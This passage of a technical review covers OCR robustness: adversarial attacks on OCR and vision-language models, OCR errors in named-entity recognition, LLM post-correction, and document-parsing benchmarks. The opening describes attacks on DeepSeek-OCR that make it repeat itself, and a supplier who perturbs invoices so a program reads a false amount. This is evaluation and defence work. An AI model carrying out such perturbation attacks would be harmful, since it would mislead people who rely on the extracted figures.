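Such control seems harder to achieve over a newer system, at least without access to its internals. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model, using only the text it returned. In a pilot on nine English pages, no altered page met the paper's standard for success, and attempts to make the model output a chosen text also failed. On a separate demonstration page, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself.

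The pilot is weak evidence of safety. An attack counted as successful only if the new output had a similarity of 5% or less to the original, so changing one amount on a page would have counted as a failure. Even the demonstration page, at 5.7%, did not qualify as a success. Sun and colleagues also had not yet compared the attack with random noise or with repeated readings of the same clean page, which would show how much of the damage came from the search.

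Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, tested six families of models that extract information from forms, receipts and other documents. In every model, moving the boxes that mark the position of the text did more damage when a search chose the movement than when it was random. *ArmorOCR* (2026) introduces a collection of distorted text that people can read but that is difficult for large multimodal models, and a training method that helps the models read it. Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025), in *TopoReformer*, write that existing defences often take a lot of computation, lower accuracy on clean images and stay vulnerable to new kinds of change. They tested their own defence on standard sets of single handwritten characters, which are much simpler than document pages.

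### Whether anyone would make such edits

Worst-case accuracy matters little for a library that indexes old newspapers, because accidental typos rarely produce the most harmful misspelling and nobody gains from making the index miss a name. Tests with realistic typos or real OCR errors give a better estimate of how often the index will miss one.

A system that works under the worst-case edit also works under accidental ones, but only if those are among the edits the tester listed. The guarantee of Jones and colleagues assumes that the first and last letters of a word stay the same, so it doesn't cover "lnes" (with a lowercase L) for "Ines". A search for harmful edits gives no such guarantee, because it may miss some.

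The stronger reply is that some people profit from a failure. Pruthi and colleagues point out that spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters. A dishonest supplier who wants a program to read a higher amount on an invoice may be able to try many versions, and needs only one to work. In that case, the average result on accidental errors is the wrong figure to rely on. How much the worst case matters depends on how many attempts the supplier gets, how much they know about the system, and whether a person checks the amount the program read against the invoice before paying.

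The objection doesn't apply to replaced names, because people have such names without trying to fool anyone. A typist probably won't repeat a misspelling, but a name like My On appears on every one of that person's invoices.

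## OCR errors passed on to named-entity recognition

To measure how OCR errors affect NER, a tester needs the OCR output, the true text and the correct entity labels for the same pages. In *When to use OCR post-correction for named entity recognition?*, Huynh, Hamdi and Doucet (2020) write that no existing dataset had all three. Researchers therefore add OCR errors to clean text that already has labels.

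### Two ways to make OCR errors

In *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) turned each sentence into an image, distorted it and ran the OCR program Tesseract on it. They then aligned the output with the original by finding the fewest character edits, as in calculating CER. In their example, "Google is a nice search engine" becomes ".Googie 1s a mice search engine". The alignment pairs "Google" with ".Googie", so the damaged word gets the label of the original.

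The OCR errors are real, but the images are simpler than most scanned pages. A single sentence has no columns for the program to run together, and modern news text lacks the old spellings found in archives. The results also depend heavily on the OCR program. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, Tesseract 4 misread 3.5% of words with speckled backgrounds and similar noise, and 14.9% with bent or skewed text. The older Tesseract 3 misread 22.7% without either kind of damage.

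The other method is modelled noise, which needs no images and draws its errors from a table of character confusions. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, applied it to one word at a time. For "Ines", the procedure would be:

1. Add an empty slot before the first letter and after every letter.
2. For each letter, draw a replacement from its row in the table. The row for I might give I 97% of the time, a lowercase L 2% of the time and nothing 1% of the time. The slots have a row too, which usually leaves them empty but sometimes inserts a letter.
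3. Remove the empty slots. If the only change was the lowercase L, the result is "lnes".

This method is fast enough to produce new errors throughout training, but it never runs two words together, and it spreads the errors too evenly. In real OCR output, some passages are perfect and others barely legible. This difference matters for NER. If ten ten-word sentences contain a total of ten wrong words, one in each, the tagger has nine correct words in every sentence. If all ten errors fall in the same sentence, the tagger probably fails on that sentence, but the other nine are unaffected.

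### NER scores by character error rate

Huynh and colleagues used English data from *An Analysis of the Performance of Named Entity Recognition* (2019). That earlier study turned the CoNLL-2003 test set into page images and added four kinds of damage, each in a sparse and a frequent version: ink bleeding through the paper, blur, worn letters and stray ink around letters. It then extracted the text with Tesseract 3.

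The table gives some of the F1 scores for the best of three neural taggers, all trained on clean text. The last column shows the scores after the spelling corrector SymSpell processed the OCR output.

| CER | WER | F1 on OCR text | F1 after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% | 8.5% | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| 1.8% | 8.6% | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| 3.6% | 20.0% | 74.1 | 78.2 |
| 4.3% | 21.8% | 68.8 | 78.7 |
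| 6.3% | 23.7% | 71.0 | 77.2 |
| 20.3% | 54.0% | 60.3 | 68.0 |

Most of the F1 loss comes at low error rates. F1 falls by ten points as CER rises from 1.8% to 3.6%, about as much as it falls between 6.3% and 20.3%. Over that first range, the share of wrong words rises from about one in twelve to one in five. However, CER alone doesn't determine the score, since all three taggers did worse at 4.3% than at 6.3%. Huynh and colleagues report scores by error rate, not by kind of damage, so the table doesn't show whether blur harms name recognition more than bleeding ink does.

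*Assessing and Minimizing the Impact of OCR Quality on Named Entity Recognition* (Hamdi, Jean-Caurant and colleagues, 2020) extended such tests to several languages and to historical newspapers from the National Library of Finland. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) cites a result from Hamdi's group in which F1 fell from 90% to 50% as CER rose from 2% to 30%.

Damage to the name itself is only part of the problem. Huynh and colleagues found three patterns:

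- Tesseract read "Japan" as "Japgfl", and none of the taggers recognised it.
- It read "Mittermayer" as "Minermayer", and the tagger still marked a person.
- It read "Charlton" correctly but garbled the words around it, with "homur" for "honour" and "recognimm" for "recognition", and the tagger got the name wrong.

The second pattern counts as a success in NER, but it can still be a failure for whoever uses the result. *In-depth analysis of the impact of OCR errors on named entity recognition* (Hamdi, Linhares Pontes and colleagues, 2022) also covers entity linking, which matches each name to the right entry in a database. A linking program that looks up "Minermayer" may find nobody or the wrong person. An F1 score for NER can therefore understate how many names a library's readers will fail to find.

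### Correcting the text before tagging

SymSpell deletes up to two letters from each word and from each dictionary entry, and treats any entry that then matches as a candidate correction. For example, "italy" and "vital" match because deleting one letter from each gives "ital". If several candidates are equally close, SymSpell picks the most common word, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Correcting the OCR output with SymSpell raised named-entity recognition scores on texts with many OCR errors but lowered them on texts with few. The corrected texts scored between 77 and 80 at character error rates up to 6.3%. SymSpell repaired much of the OCR damage, but it also changed correct names, such as the city "Al-ain", which became "Again". When a text had few OCR errors, these wrong changes outweighed the repairs.

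Huynh and colleagues conclude that correction helps when CER is between 2% and 10%. Their data don't establish either limit precisely. They had no text between 1.8% and 3.6%, so the lower limit could be anywhere in that range. At a CER of 20.3%, correction still added 7.7 points, though the resulting score was still poor, at 68.0.

An OCR corrector that is more accurate overall can still be worse for names. Namysl and colleagues compared Hunspell, a common spelling checker, with Natas, a neural corrector that they had trained on OCR errors. On the Tesseract 3 text, Hunspell raised NER F1 from 80.48 to 82.17, while Natas lowered it to 77.80. Natas did better than Hunspell on part-of-speech tagging, which labels every word. The researchers inspected its output and found that it was generally more accurate but had trouble with words in names, which are rare in ordinary text. They had also added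 every word in the test set to both correctors' dictionaries, which no real user could do, because the correctors otherwise changed too many correct words.

### Training the tagger on errors

Noise-aware training leaves the text alone and changes the tagger. In the 2020 paper, Namysl and colleagues made a damaged copy of each training sentence and had the tagger learn from both versions. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the tagger's labels get worse:

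total loss = loss on the clean sentence + α × loss on the damaged copy

The weight α sets how much the damaged copy counts, and the researchers set it to 1 for their main results. They also tried a version in which the second term measures how much the tagger's predictions for the two copies differ, regardless of the correct labels. This version, the training counterpart of a consistency test, usually did slightly worse.

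The table shows F1 scores for three taggers before and after training with the formula above. FLAIR represents text letter by letter. GermEval is a German dataset.

| Tagger and test set | Clean, before | Clean, after | OCR errors, before | OCR errors, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAIR, CoNLL-2003 English | 92.05 | 92.56 | 76.44 | 84.79 |
| BERT, CoNLL-2003 English | 90.91 | 90.84 | 68.23 | 79.34 |
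| FLAIR, GermEval | 85.05 | 84.84 | 58.64 | 72.02 |

Training on text with random character errors recovered about half of the lost performance and barely reduced performance on clean text, although the errors did not resemble those in the test. Insertions, deletions and replacements were equally likely, and a replaced letter could become any other. Training on Tesseract's actual confusions was at most slightly better.

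In 2021 the researchers trained a tagger with more realistic errors, generated by a neural network that had learned to imitate Tesseract 4. On the most damaged Tesseract 4 text, its F1 was 89.39, compared with 88.62 for a tagger trained with the confusion table. On Tesseract 3 text, the scores were 85.38 and 85.29. The realistic errors helped mainly on text from the program they imitated, so a library whose scans have gone through several OCR programs may gain little from them.

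Retraining a tagger's language model on OCR text before NER training can improve its results on OCR text. When Namysl and colleagues did this with FLAIR, F1 on the Tesseract 3 text rose from 80.48 to 83.83, and to 87.28 when they combined the retraining with random errors. *A Benchmark of NER Approaches in Historical Documents* also reports that pre-training and fine-tuning improve newer taggers on noisy OCR text.

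None of this corrects the OCR errors in the text. A tagger that has learned to label "lnes Duarte" as a person still outputs the misspelled name, and misread amounts also remain uncorrected.

### Whether strong language models make OCR noise harmless

A large language model has seen so much text that it might read through OCR errors as a person does. Greif, Griesshaber and Greif (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition*, tested this on thirty pages from German city directories of the 18th and 19th centuries. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had to sort each entry into first names, surname, occupation and address. They did so once from the true text and once from OCR text. The table shows the percentage of fields that matched the correct answer closely enough:

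| Field | Gemini, true text | Gemini, OCR text | GPT-4o, true text | GPT-4o, OCR text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First names | 96.55 | 95.72 | 92.76 | 92.27 |
| Surname | 97.70 | 97.70 | 95.07 | 88.65 |
| Occupation | 81.58 | 74.01 | 86.84 | 82.40 |
| Address | 93.26 | 87.01 | 89.31 | 87.01 |

Greif and colleagues conclude that OCR noise only marginally lowers accuracy, reporting that Gemini's overall score fell from 89.32% on the true text to 88.61% on the OCR text. Every entry has the same four fields, so the overall score should equal the average of the four field scores. It does for the OCR text, but the field scores for the true text average 92.3%, which makes the drop 3.7 points instead of 0.7. The overall score for the true text probably includes directories that the field scores leave out. GPT-4o's average field score fell by 3.4 points.

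The losses also vary by entity type. Gemini lost nothing on surnames but more than six points each on occupations and addresses, while GPT-4o lost the most on surnames. A historian counting bakers would get worse results from Gemini than the overall score suggests.

Even the result for names depends on lenient scoring. A field counts as correct if it is similar enough to the true one, so a stray full stop or a misread letter doesn't matter. When fields had to match exactly, Gemini's score for surnames fell from 94.90% to 91.28%. Under the lenient rule, serious errors in a long field can also count as correct. "Deutschstr. 210" has a similarity of 0.97 to "Deutschstr. 270", above the required 0.9, though they are different houses.

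It is also unclear how hard the test was. The paper describes the OCR text in one place as the raw output of Transkribus Print M1, which had a CER of 3.67%, but elsewhere refers to corrected text, and the best correction brought the CER down to 0.84%. A small loss would be far less impressive if the text had been corrected. The researchers also left out any directory for which a model returned the wrong number of entries, so the scores exclude some of the worst failures.

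Piryani and colleagues found larger losses when six language models answered questions about old documents. Many of the answers were names, dates or numbers. On the English texts, which had an average CER of 9.9%, OCR errors lowered Gemma-2's score for similarity of meaning by only 5%, from 62.90 to 59.70. Its share of exactly right answers, which matters more for questions about dates, fell by 23%, from 19.05% to 14.75%.

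Current models are much better than these and would probably lose less accuracy. But no model can correct every OCR error from the text alone. A model can work out that "Japgfl" is Japan if the sentence is about Tokyo. If OCR has turned 1,850 into 1,350, though, nothing in "Paid to Ines Duarte, 1,350 EUR" reveals the error, and even a stronger model would miss it unless another part of the invoice gives the total. OCR noise can become harmless where the context determines the right reading, but the context often doesn't do so for house numbers, amounts and unusual surnames.

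### Repair with and without the image

Giving the model the page image as well removes that limit, because the model can check doubtful characters against it. Greif and colleagues gave Gemini both the image and the Transkribus output and asked for a corrected transcription. The CER fell from 3.67% to 0.84%, below the 1.27% that Gemini achieved from the image alone. In a directory from Riga, however, correction raised the CER from 1.68% to 1.98%.

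Libraries with millions of scanned pages often can't afford to run OCR on the images again. In *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models repair old OCR text without the images. Four teams corrected 740 passages from English, French and German newspapers and books.

The organisers ranked the systems by error rate, using the same formula as OCR-D. They added a preference score to show how consistently a system helps. Each passage counts +1 if the correction lowered its error rate, 0 if the rate stayed the same and −1 if it rose, and the score is the average. These are the best results for the three teams that covered every test set:

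| System | Team | Error rate | Preference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | none | 2.26% | 0 |
| L3i | University of La Rochelle | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| BLOCR | British Library | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| BnF-Mistral | National Library of France and Mistral AI | 0.50% | 0.90 |

The winners had trained their model further on about 80 billion tokens of text, mostly pre-1900 French documents, and then on pairs of OCR output and true text. The model retried corrections that an automatic check flagged as suspicious, up to three times, which reduced the flagged share from 42% to 6%.

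The results of the fourth team, Zakaria-ENSIAS, show why the competition needed both measures. On the French texts, its system had a preference score of 0.595, so it improved most passages, yet it raised the error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%. A few passages made much worse can outweigh many small improvements. For example, if the error rate falls from 2% to 1% in nine passages and rises from 2% to 15% in a tenth, the preference score is 0.8, but the mean error rate rises from 2% to 2.4%.

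Correction improved text that was already good much less. The best system reduced the error rate from 0.40% to 0.29% on the cleanest German set, and from 5.46% to 0.82% on the most damaged one. Ehrmann and colleagues warn that unnecessary edits remain a risk on clean text, a problem SymSpell also had at error rates below 2%.

The competition did not measure NER. Before comparing texts, its scorer lowercases them and replaces punctuation with spaces, although casing and punctuation both matter for NER. A corrector that lowercased every capital letter would lose no points, but the casing experiments suggest that some taggers would then miss most of the names. Changing "1,850" to "1.850" would also lose no points.

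### When correction made the text worse

*A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* reports the opposite result for Spanish works on the Visigoths. The researchers passed the output of five text-extraction systems to Qwen3-8B, a small language model, one paragraph at a time. Accuracy (100% minus the character error rate) fell for all five systems. For Marker, the best system, it fell from 98.70% to 82.82%, and on clean scans from 99.56% to 51.66%.

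Changing a few words can't lower accuracy that far, so the model must have dropped or added long stretches of text. The paper mentions that the model sometimes returned explanations instead of the corrected paragraph. Zakaria-ENSIAS used the same model in the competition and reduced the error rate on the English texts from 2.15% to 1.76%. That team removed the model's commentary and rejected any output that was much shorter or longer than the input. The comparison is rough because the languages and documents differ, but these checks probably explain part of the difference in results.

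Some of the errors would have passed a length check. The books use the Latin word "possessores", meaning landholders, and the model changed it to the Spanish "poseedores". The model had instructions to keep the content unchanged but also to correct spelling mistakes, and "possessores" looks like a spelling mistake in a Spanish text. It also failed to correct "vándulos" to "vándalos" (Vandals).

Correction also had mixed effects on question answering. When Piryani and colleagues had Gemma-2 correct the OCR text first, the share of exactly right answers to 513 English questions rose from 9.36% to 12.28%. But the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 46.20% to 43.08% in their table, although they write that correction improved all their measures. Correction may therefore have removed or altered some of the answers.

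### Fluent errors

An OCR error that produces a real word, such as "poseedores" in a Spanish book, is harder to notice than one that produces nonsense, such as "Japgfl". Readers have no reason to check the real word against the scan, and a spelling checker won't flag it.

Correction can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose OCR misreads 20 words on a page, and none of the results is a real word. A language model restores 15 of them and turns the other five into real but wrong words. The error rate falls by three quarters, but a spelling checker that would have flagged all 20 original errors would miss the five that remain.

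If a corrector replaces a garbled surname with a more common one, the result can be worse than a missed label. The tagger will mark the wrong name as a person, and the index will list somebody who isn't on the page. A search for the right person will fail without any sign of an error. One way to catch such changes is to keep the original OCR output, list every word the corrector altered, and have someone check the altered names and numbers against the image.

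## Damaged and photographed pages in PureDocBench and OCR-Robust

Checking a doubtful name against the page image works only if the image is legible. Many aren't, because people photograph invoices at an angle and in poor light. Most of the experiments so far changed the text or measured errors that OCR had already put into it. Two suites from 2026 measure how well systems read damaged images. PureDocBench compares simulated damage with real photographs of the same pages, and OCR-Robust applies five distortions chosen partly because they separate strong models from weak ones.

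### Pages generated from source code

A tester who scores OCR needs the true text, and reference transcriptions often contain mistakes. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduces PureDocBench, gives examples from OmniDocBench, a widely used earlier benchmark whose reference text has missing words, extra words and damaged tables. PureDocBench takes both the page image and the true text from the same source code:

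1. A language model writes a page in HTML and CSS, the code behind web pages, following a prompt that sets the type of document, its layout and its language.
2. People reject pages with broken layouts or repetitive content.
3. A browser turns the code into an image.
4. A language model extracts the text, tables, formulas and reading order from the same code. Programs and human reviewers then check the result.

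A language model can still make mistakes in the last step, but the reviewers can look up the right answer in the code. Because the content is new, the tested models are also less likely to have been trained on these pages. The method yielded 1,475 pages in ten domains, including finance, medicine and certificates. Most are in Chinese or English, so the results provide little evidence about other scripts. HTML also can't reproduce much handwriting or many old books, so a library that scans 19th-century newspapers would need a different test.

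Each page comes in three versions, which makes 4,425 images:

| Version | How the developers made it |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | The browser's image, unchanged |
| Digital | Software adds one of ten kinds of damage, such as aged paper, bleeding ink, fax quality, uneven lighting or warping |
| Real | A phone photographs a print, a photocopy or a screen, or a screenshot goes through social-media compression |

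The true text is the same for all three versions, so this is a paired test. A drop in score from one to another can't come from harder content.

### Three scores in one

For each version, the benchmark calculates an overall score out of 100:

overall = ((1 − text error) × 100 + formula score + table score) / 3

The text error is the edit distance between the output and the true text, scaled to between 0 and 1. For formulas, the scorer draws the model's formula as an image and matches its characters with those of the true formula. For tables, it counts the edits needed to turn the model's arrangement of rows and cells into the true one. On clean pages, the specialised model TeleOCR had a text error of 0.120, a formula score of 82.33 and a table score of 91.12. Converting the text error to a score of 88.0 and averaging the three gives (88.0 + 82.33 + 91.12) / 3 = 87.15, which matches the published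 87.16 apart from rounding.

The equal weights may not suit every user. OpenOCR scores zero on tables, so it gets only 32.70 on clean pages, about half the score of PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (64.46). But OpenOCR transcribes running text better, with a text score of 64.6 against 56.8, so it is the better choice of the two for a publisher of novels.

The overall score also leaves out reading order, which the benchmark reports separately. GLM-5.3-Flash has the best average over the three versions, 79.69, but its reading-order score is 60.37, compared with 75.14 for TeleOCR.

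### Results for 58 models

The 58 models lost an average of 3.34 points on simulated damage and 11.61 points on real capture. The loss varied by model type. General-purpose vision-language models, such as Gemini and Claude, handle all kinds of images, while specialist parsers only read documents. Some parsers read the page in one pass, and others first find its regions and then read each one. The losses in the table below come from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, and the average clean and real scores are calculated from its results for individual models.

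| Type of model | Models | Clean score | Loss on simulated damage | Loss on real capture | Real score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose | 26 | 69.6 | 1.84 | 9.30 | 60.3 |
| Specialist, one pass | 19 | 68.9 | 4.14 | 12.99 | 55.9 |
| Specialist, several stages | 13 | 67.3 | 5.17 | 14.23 | 53.0 |

The averages for the three types are within 2.3 points of each other on clean pages but more than seven points apart on real captures, so a buyer can't rely on clean scores alone to compare how the types handle phone photographs. General-purpose models were probably trained on far more photographs. Systems with several stages are also vulnerable because a bent page can cause errors in the stage that finds the regions, which leaves the reading stage with the wrong pieces.

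TeleOCR scores highest on clean pages (87.16), GLM-5.3-Flash on simulated damage (81.03) and Gemini 3.6 Flash on real captures (75.73). TeleOCR scores 18.08 points lower on real captures than on clean pages and comes eighth, behind six general-purpose models and one other specialist. *TeleOCR* (2026) reports that the model has the best results among one-pass parsers on the real-capture part of Wild-OmniDocBench, another set of printed, deformed and photographed pages. So a model that beats other specialists on one set of photographs may not beat general-purpose models on another.

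Two results don't fit the pattern. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored higher on real captures (71.98) than on clean pages (70.04), and Claude Opus 5 lost more on simulated damage (10.05 points) than on real capture (7.72). A photograph can't be more legible than the image it was taken from, so something other than legibility must have lowered Gemini's clean score. Outputs that broke off early or were in the wrong format would have this effect. Similar problems may explain some of the other models' differences.

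Scores also varied widely by document type. Across the 53 models with results by domain, the mean score over all three versions was 82.9 for academic pages and 42.0 for certificates. GLM-5.3-Flash led in five of the ten domains, but TeleOCR scored highest on financial pages, and FD-RL, a specialist model with 4 billion parameters, scored highest on certificates.

### Why simulated damage understates the real kind

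Models lost about three and a half times as many points to real capture as to simulated damage. That ratio depends partly on the severity of the simulated damage, which PureDocBench fixed at 0.6 and calls moderate. A higher value would presumably have produced larger losses. PureDocBench also gave each page only one of the ten kinds of damage, so a fax-quality page has several flaws typical of faxes but isn't also creased or in shadow.

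A photograph can combine several of these problems. *MDPBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes photographs of deliberately bent and wrinkled printed pages, taken from the side and upside down, indoors and outdoors. The images have glare, shadows and the rippled patterns that appear in photographs of screens. Some backgrounds contain other text, which a system might transcribe as part of the page.

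Photographs can also lose detail that simulation keeps. A long web page has to fit into one picture, which makes its letters tiny. Two annotators inspected 492 unusually long or narrow pages in PureDocBench and found 83 whose real capture they could not read reliably, although the clean and simulated versions were legible. Excluding these images raised the real-capture score by an average of 2.32 points across 51 models, so around a fifth of the average loss may come from images that people can't read either.

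This estimate could be too high or too low. The recalculation drops the 83 pages from the real captures but keeps their clean versions. If long pages are harder to parse even when clean, part of the gain comes from removing difficult content. The annotators also looked only at pages with extreme proportions, so images that are illegible for other reasons, such as darkness, may still be in the test. The ranking hardly changed, and no model moved more than two places.

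The shape of the page matters a great deal as well. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DocPTBench*, compared original pages with photographed ones and with photographs that a commercial tool had flattened. Photographing raised the error by about 25 percentage points for specialists and 18 for general-purpose models. These are the error rates of two specialists on English pages:

| Model | Original | Photographed | Flattened |
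| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 10.5% | 37.5% | 15.9% |
| dots.ocr | 12.5% | 33.7% | 16.3% |

Flattening removed about 80% of the added error for both models, so bent and slanted lines probably caused most of it. The tool's name suggests that it also crops and enhances pictures, which may explain some of the recovery. But 981 of the 1,381 photographs were simulated, so software can evidently do severe damage if it distorts the page enough. PureDocBench's simulated versions do less harm than its real captures at the chosen settings, but that need not be true of every simulation.

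A tester might then raise the severity until the simulated loss matches the real one, but the right setting for one system can be wrong for another. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tested simulated scans of born-digital documents. When Tesseract supplied the text, the score for right answers fell from 0.825 to 0.244, much as it had on real scans. When a vision-language model read the simulated scans, the combined score for answers and evidence was still 0.756. With the same model, only 17.6% of answers were right on the real scans, so the simulation missed most of that model's failure.

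The real scans in that experiment were also different documents. They had eight pages each, four times as many blocks of text, and codes that a model could not guess from convention. The fall to 17.6% therefore reflects harder content as well as damage. PureDocBench's matched pages avoid this problem, so its gap of 3.34 against 11.61 is the better evidence, though less dramatic.

### A missing 25% and a changed total

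Some of the errors in PureDocBench occur on clean pages. One page rates a company on environmental, social and governance criteria and gives each a weight. Logics-Parsing-v2 left out the label "Social" and its 25% weight but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores, with nothing in the output to mark the gap. On a shipping document, GLM-OCR changed a total of USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00 but correctly transcribed the same amount written out in words, so a program that compared the two would catch the mistake.

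Such errors barely affect the score. On an otherwise correct page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit in the running text lowers the text score by 0.05 points and the overall score by less than 0.02. Leaving out "Social" and "25%" lowers the overall score by about 0.15 points. Pass-or-fail checks on selected facts, as in olmOCR-Bench, would give these errors more weight.

The matched versions help to find the cause of an error. MinerU2.5-Pro left "Hazelnut" out of a dish name on a creased menu photographed at an angle but included it when reading the clean and simulated versions, so the photograph probably caused the error. Gemini-3.1-Pro read a growth rate of +11% as 112% on a page with simulated uneven lighting, where the figure was still easy to read, but read it correctly in the real capture. The lighting may not have caused that error, and only repeated readings of the same image could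 rule out chance.

Many of the wrong values look plausible, like the fluent errors that language models introduce when they correct OCR text. On a compressed screenshot, one model changed a subscription price of $99–499 per month to $39–99.

### OvisOCR3 and training on photographs

The gap between specialists and general-purpose models narrowed within weeks. The September 2026 results for PureDocBench include OvisOCR2, a specialist from Alibaba with 0.8 billion parameters. It was among the best on clean pages, but *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) had already noted that it trailed strong general-purpose models on real captures. In October, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, presented a successor of the same size:

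| Model | Clean | Digital | Real | Loss from clean to real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OvisOCR2 | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 | 15.04 |
| OvisOCR3 | 85.89 | 82.98 | 78.05 | 7.84 |

On all three versions, OvisOCR3 beats every model it was compared with, including much larger general-purpose ones. It also loses less on real capture than the general-purpose average of 9.30. A small specialist can therefore read photographs well, and the September averages reflect the specialists available then more than any limit of the specialist design.

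Its training data included photographed and damaged pages, which probably helped. But its training also differed in other ways, such as having five larger models teach the small one, and Xia and colleagues don't measure the effect of the photographs alone. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeVisDoc*, provide similarly indirect evidence. They trained a specialist on varied documents, including some with simulated damage, then trained it further on the weaknesses they measured. The second stage raised the larger model's real-capture score by 4.03 points, with smaller gains on clean pages. They point out that this stage combined several changes, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

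Alibaba tested its own model and took most of the competing scores from the benchmark's leaderboard. It also ran PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 itself, and that model scored 70.52 on clean pages, compared with 64.46 on the leaderboard. The model's loss on real capture differed much less, at 9.69 points in Alibaba's run and 10.22 on the leaderboard. If that holds for other models, comparing losses from different sources is safer than comparing scores, and the drop in loss from 15.04 to 7.84 points is far larger than a change of set-up would explain.

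Xia and colleagues also report results for Real5-OmniDocBench, which repeats the same 1,355 pages under five separate conditions. These are four of the models:

| Model | Scanned | Bent | Photographed from a screen | Poorly lit | Tilted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OvisOCR3 | 93.76 | 93.20 | 93.62 | 94.10 | 93.47 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.08 | 89.62 | 89.58 | 89.91 | 89.61 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 92.11 | 88.72 | 91.29 | 91.31 | 81.26 |
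| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.59 | 66.53 | 71.65 | 76.02 | 61.28 |

DeepSeek-OCR 2 is half a point behind Kimi K2.6 on scans and 28 points behind on tilted pages. An archive with flatbed scanners could use either model. MinerU2.5-Pro scores about 11 points lower on tilted pages than on scans, by far its largest loss. Straightening the images first could probably prevent much of that loss. An average over the five conditions would hide these differences between scans and tilted pages.

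### Choosing five corruptions out of 18

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces OCR-Robust, which tests whether a model can read an image and work out the answer to a question about it. Its 812 questions cover things like the total on a receipt or the percentage increase in a chart. Only the answer is graded, so a misread digit counts only if it makes the answer wrong.

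The researchers started with 18 kinds of image damage, or corruptions, and tried each on six models with 100 questions. They used four levels of severity, set so that different corruptions changed the look of an image by similar amounts. They then calculated each model's retention, which is its accuracy on damaged images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, and scored every corruption on three criteria:

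- impact = average of (1 − retention) over models and severities
- separation = average difference in retention between two models
- steadiness = 1 − share of increases in severity after which accuracy rose

The table shows eight of the 18.

| Corruption | Impact | Separation | Steadiness | Chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixelation | 0.461 | 0.295 | 0.722 | no |
| Glass blur (as if seen through textured glass) | 0.445 | 0.258 | 0.667 | yes |
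| Elastic deformation | 0.310 | 0.211 | 0.889 | yes |
| Motion blur | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.611 | yes |
| Defocus blur | 0.269 | 0.207 | 0.778 | no |
| Colour shift | 0.230 | 0.112 | 0.833 | yes |
| Snow | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.778 | yes |
| Darkening | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.667 | no |

Cheng and colleagues excluded pixelation, despite its high impact, because it made letters unrecognisable even at moderate severity. They also left out defocus blur, which scored about as well as snow, because they already had two kinds of blur and wanted different types of damage.

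Some of the chosen corruptions were weakest on steadiness. For motion blur, accuracy rose in seven of the 18 steps (six models, three increases in severity each), even though the blur became stronger. Chance probably accounts for much of this, because there were only 100 questions. The researchers redrew the 100 questions at random 1,000 times and repeated the selection each time. Elastic deformation made the final five in 98.4% of the draws, but colour shift did so in only 44.2%. The researchers accept that another set of corruptions could have served as well.

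These criteria suit a test that compares models, but not an estimate of how often a system will fail in use. The five chosen corruptions had an average impact of 0.30 in the pilot, while all 18 averaged 0.18, so the selection makes the test harsher. The average over all 18 isn't a field estimate either, because it gives snow the same weight as poor light, although few people photograph receipts in snow. To estimate its own failure rate, a company would have to weight each kind of damage by how often it occurs in its images. Cheng and colleagues state that they don't aim to simulate real-world damage.

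### Average retention, worst-case retention and the combined index

The final test applies the five corruptions at three severities each, which makes 15 conditions. It summarises a model's results in three numbers:

average retention = average over conditions of the smaller of (damaged accuracy / clean accuracy) and 1

worst-case retention = lowest damaged accuracy / clean accuracy

combined index = cube root of (clean accuracy / 100 × average retention × worst-case retention)

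Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right on clean images and 78%, 76%, 75%, 74% and 44% under five kinds of damage. The ratios to the clean score are 0.975, 0.95, 0.9375, 0.925 and 0.55. Average retention is their mean, 0.8675, and worst-case retention is the lowest, 0.55. The combined index is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8675 × 0.55, or 0.73.

A second model with the same clean score might get 69.4% under every kind of damage. Its average retention would also be 0.87, but so would its worst-case retention, and its index would be 0.84. Average retention can therefore be the same for a model that handles every kind of damage except one, such as colour shift, and a model that is slightly worse under all of them. The first model is better for someone who never encounters the fifth kind of damage.

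Worst-case retention is based on the single worst condition, which is less strict than taking the worst case for each text, as researchers do with misspellings. If blur makes a model fail on ten questions and snow makes it fail on ten others, worst-case retention reflects only ten of the twenty failures, because accuracy drops by ten questions in either condition. It is also biased downward, because the lowest of 15 results is low partly by chance. Even a model that damage didn't affect would usually score below 1.

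### Charts and tables

One part of OCR-Robust has 482 questions about documents, signs, receipts and similar text. The other has 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Cheng and colleagues report that mean worst-case retention fell from 0.826 on the first part to 0.676 on the second. (The 18 systems in their results table average 0.828 and 0.685, so the reported means may include models that the table leaves out.)

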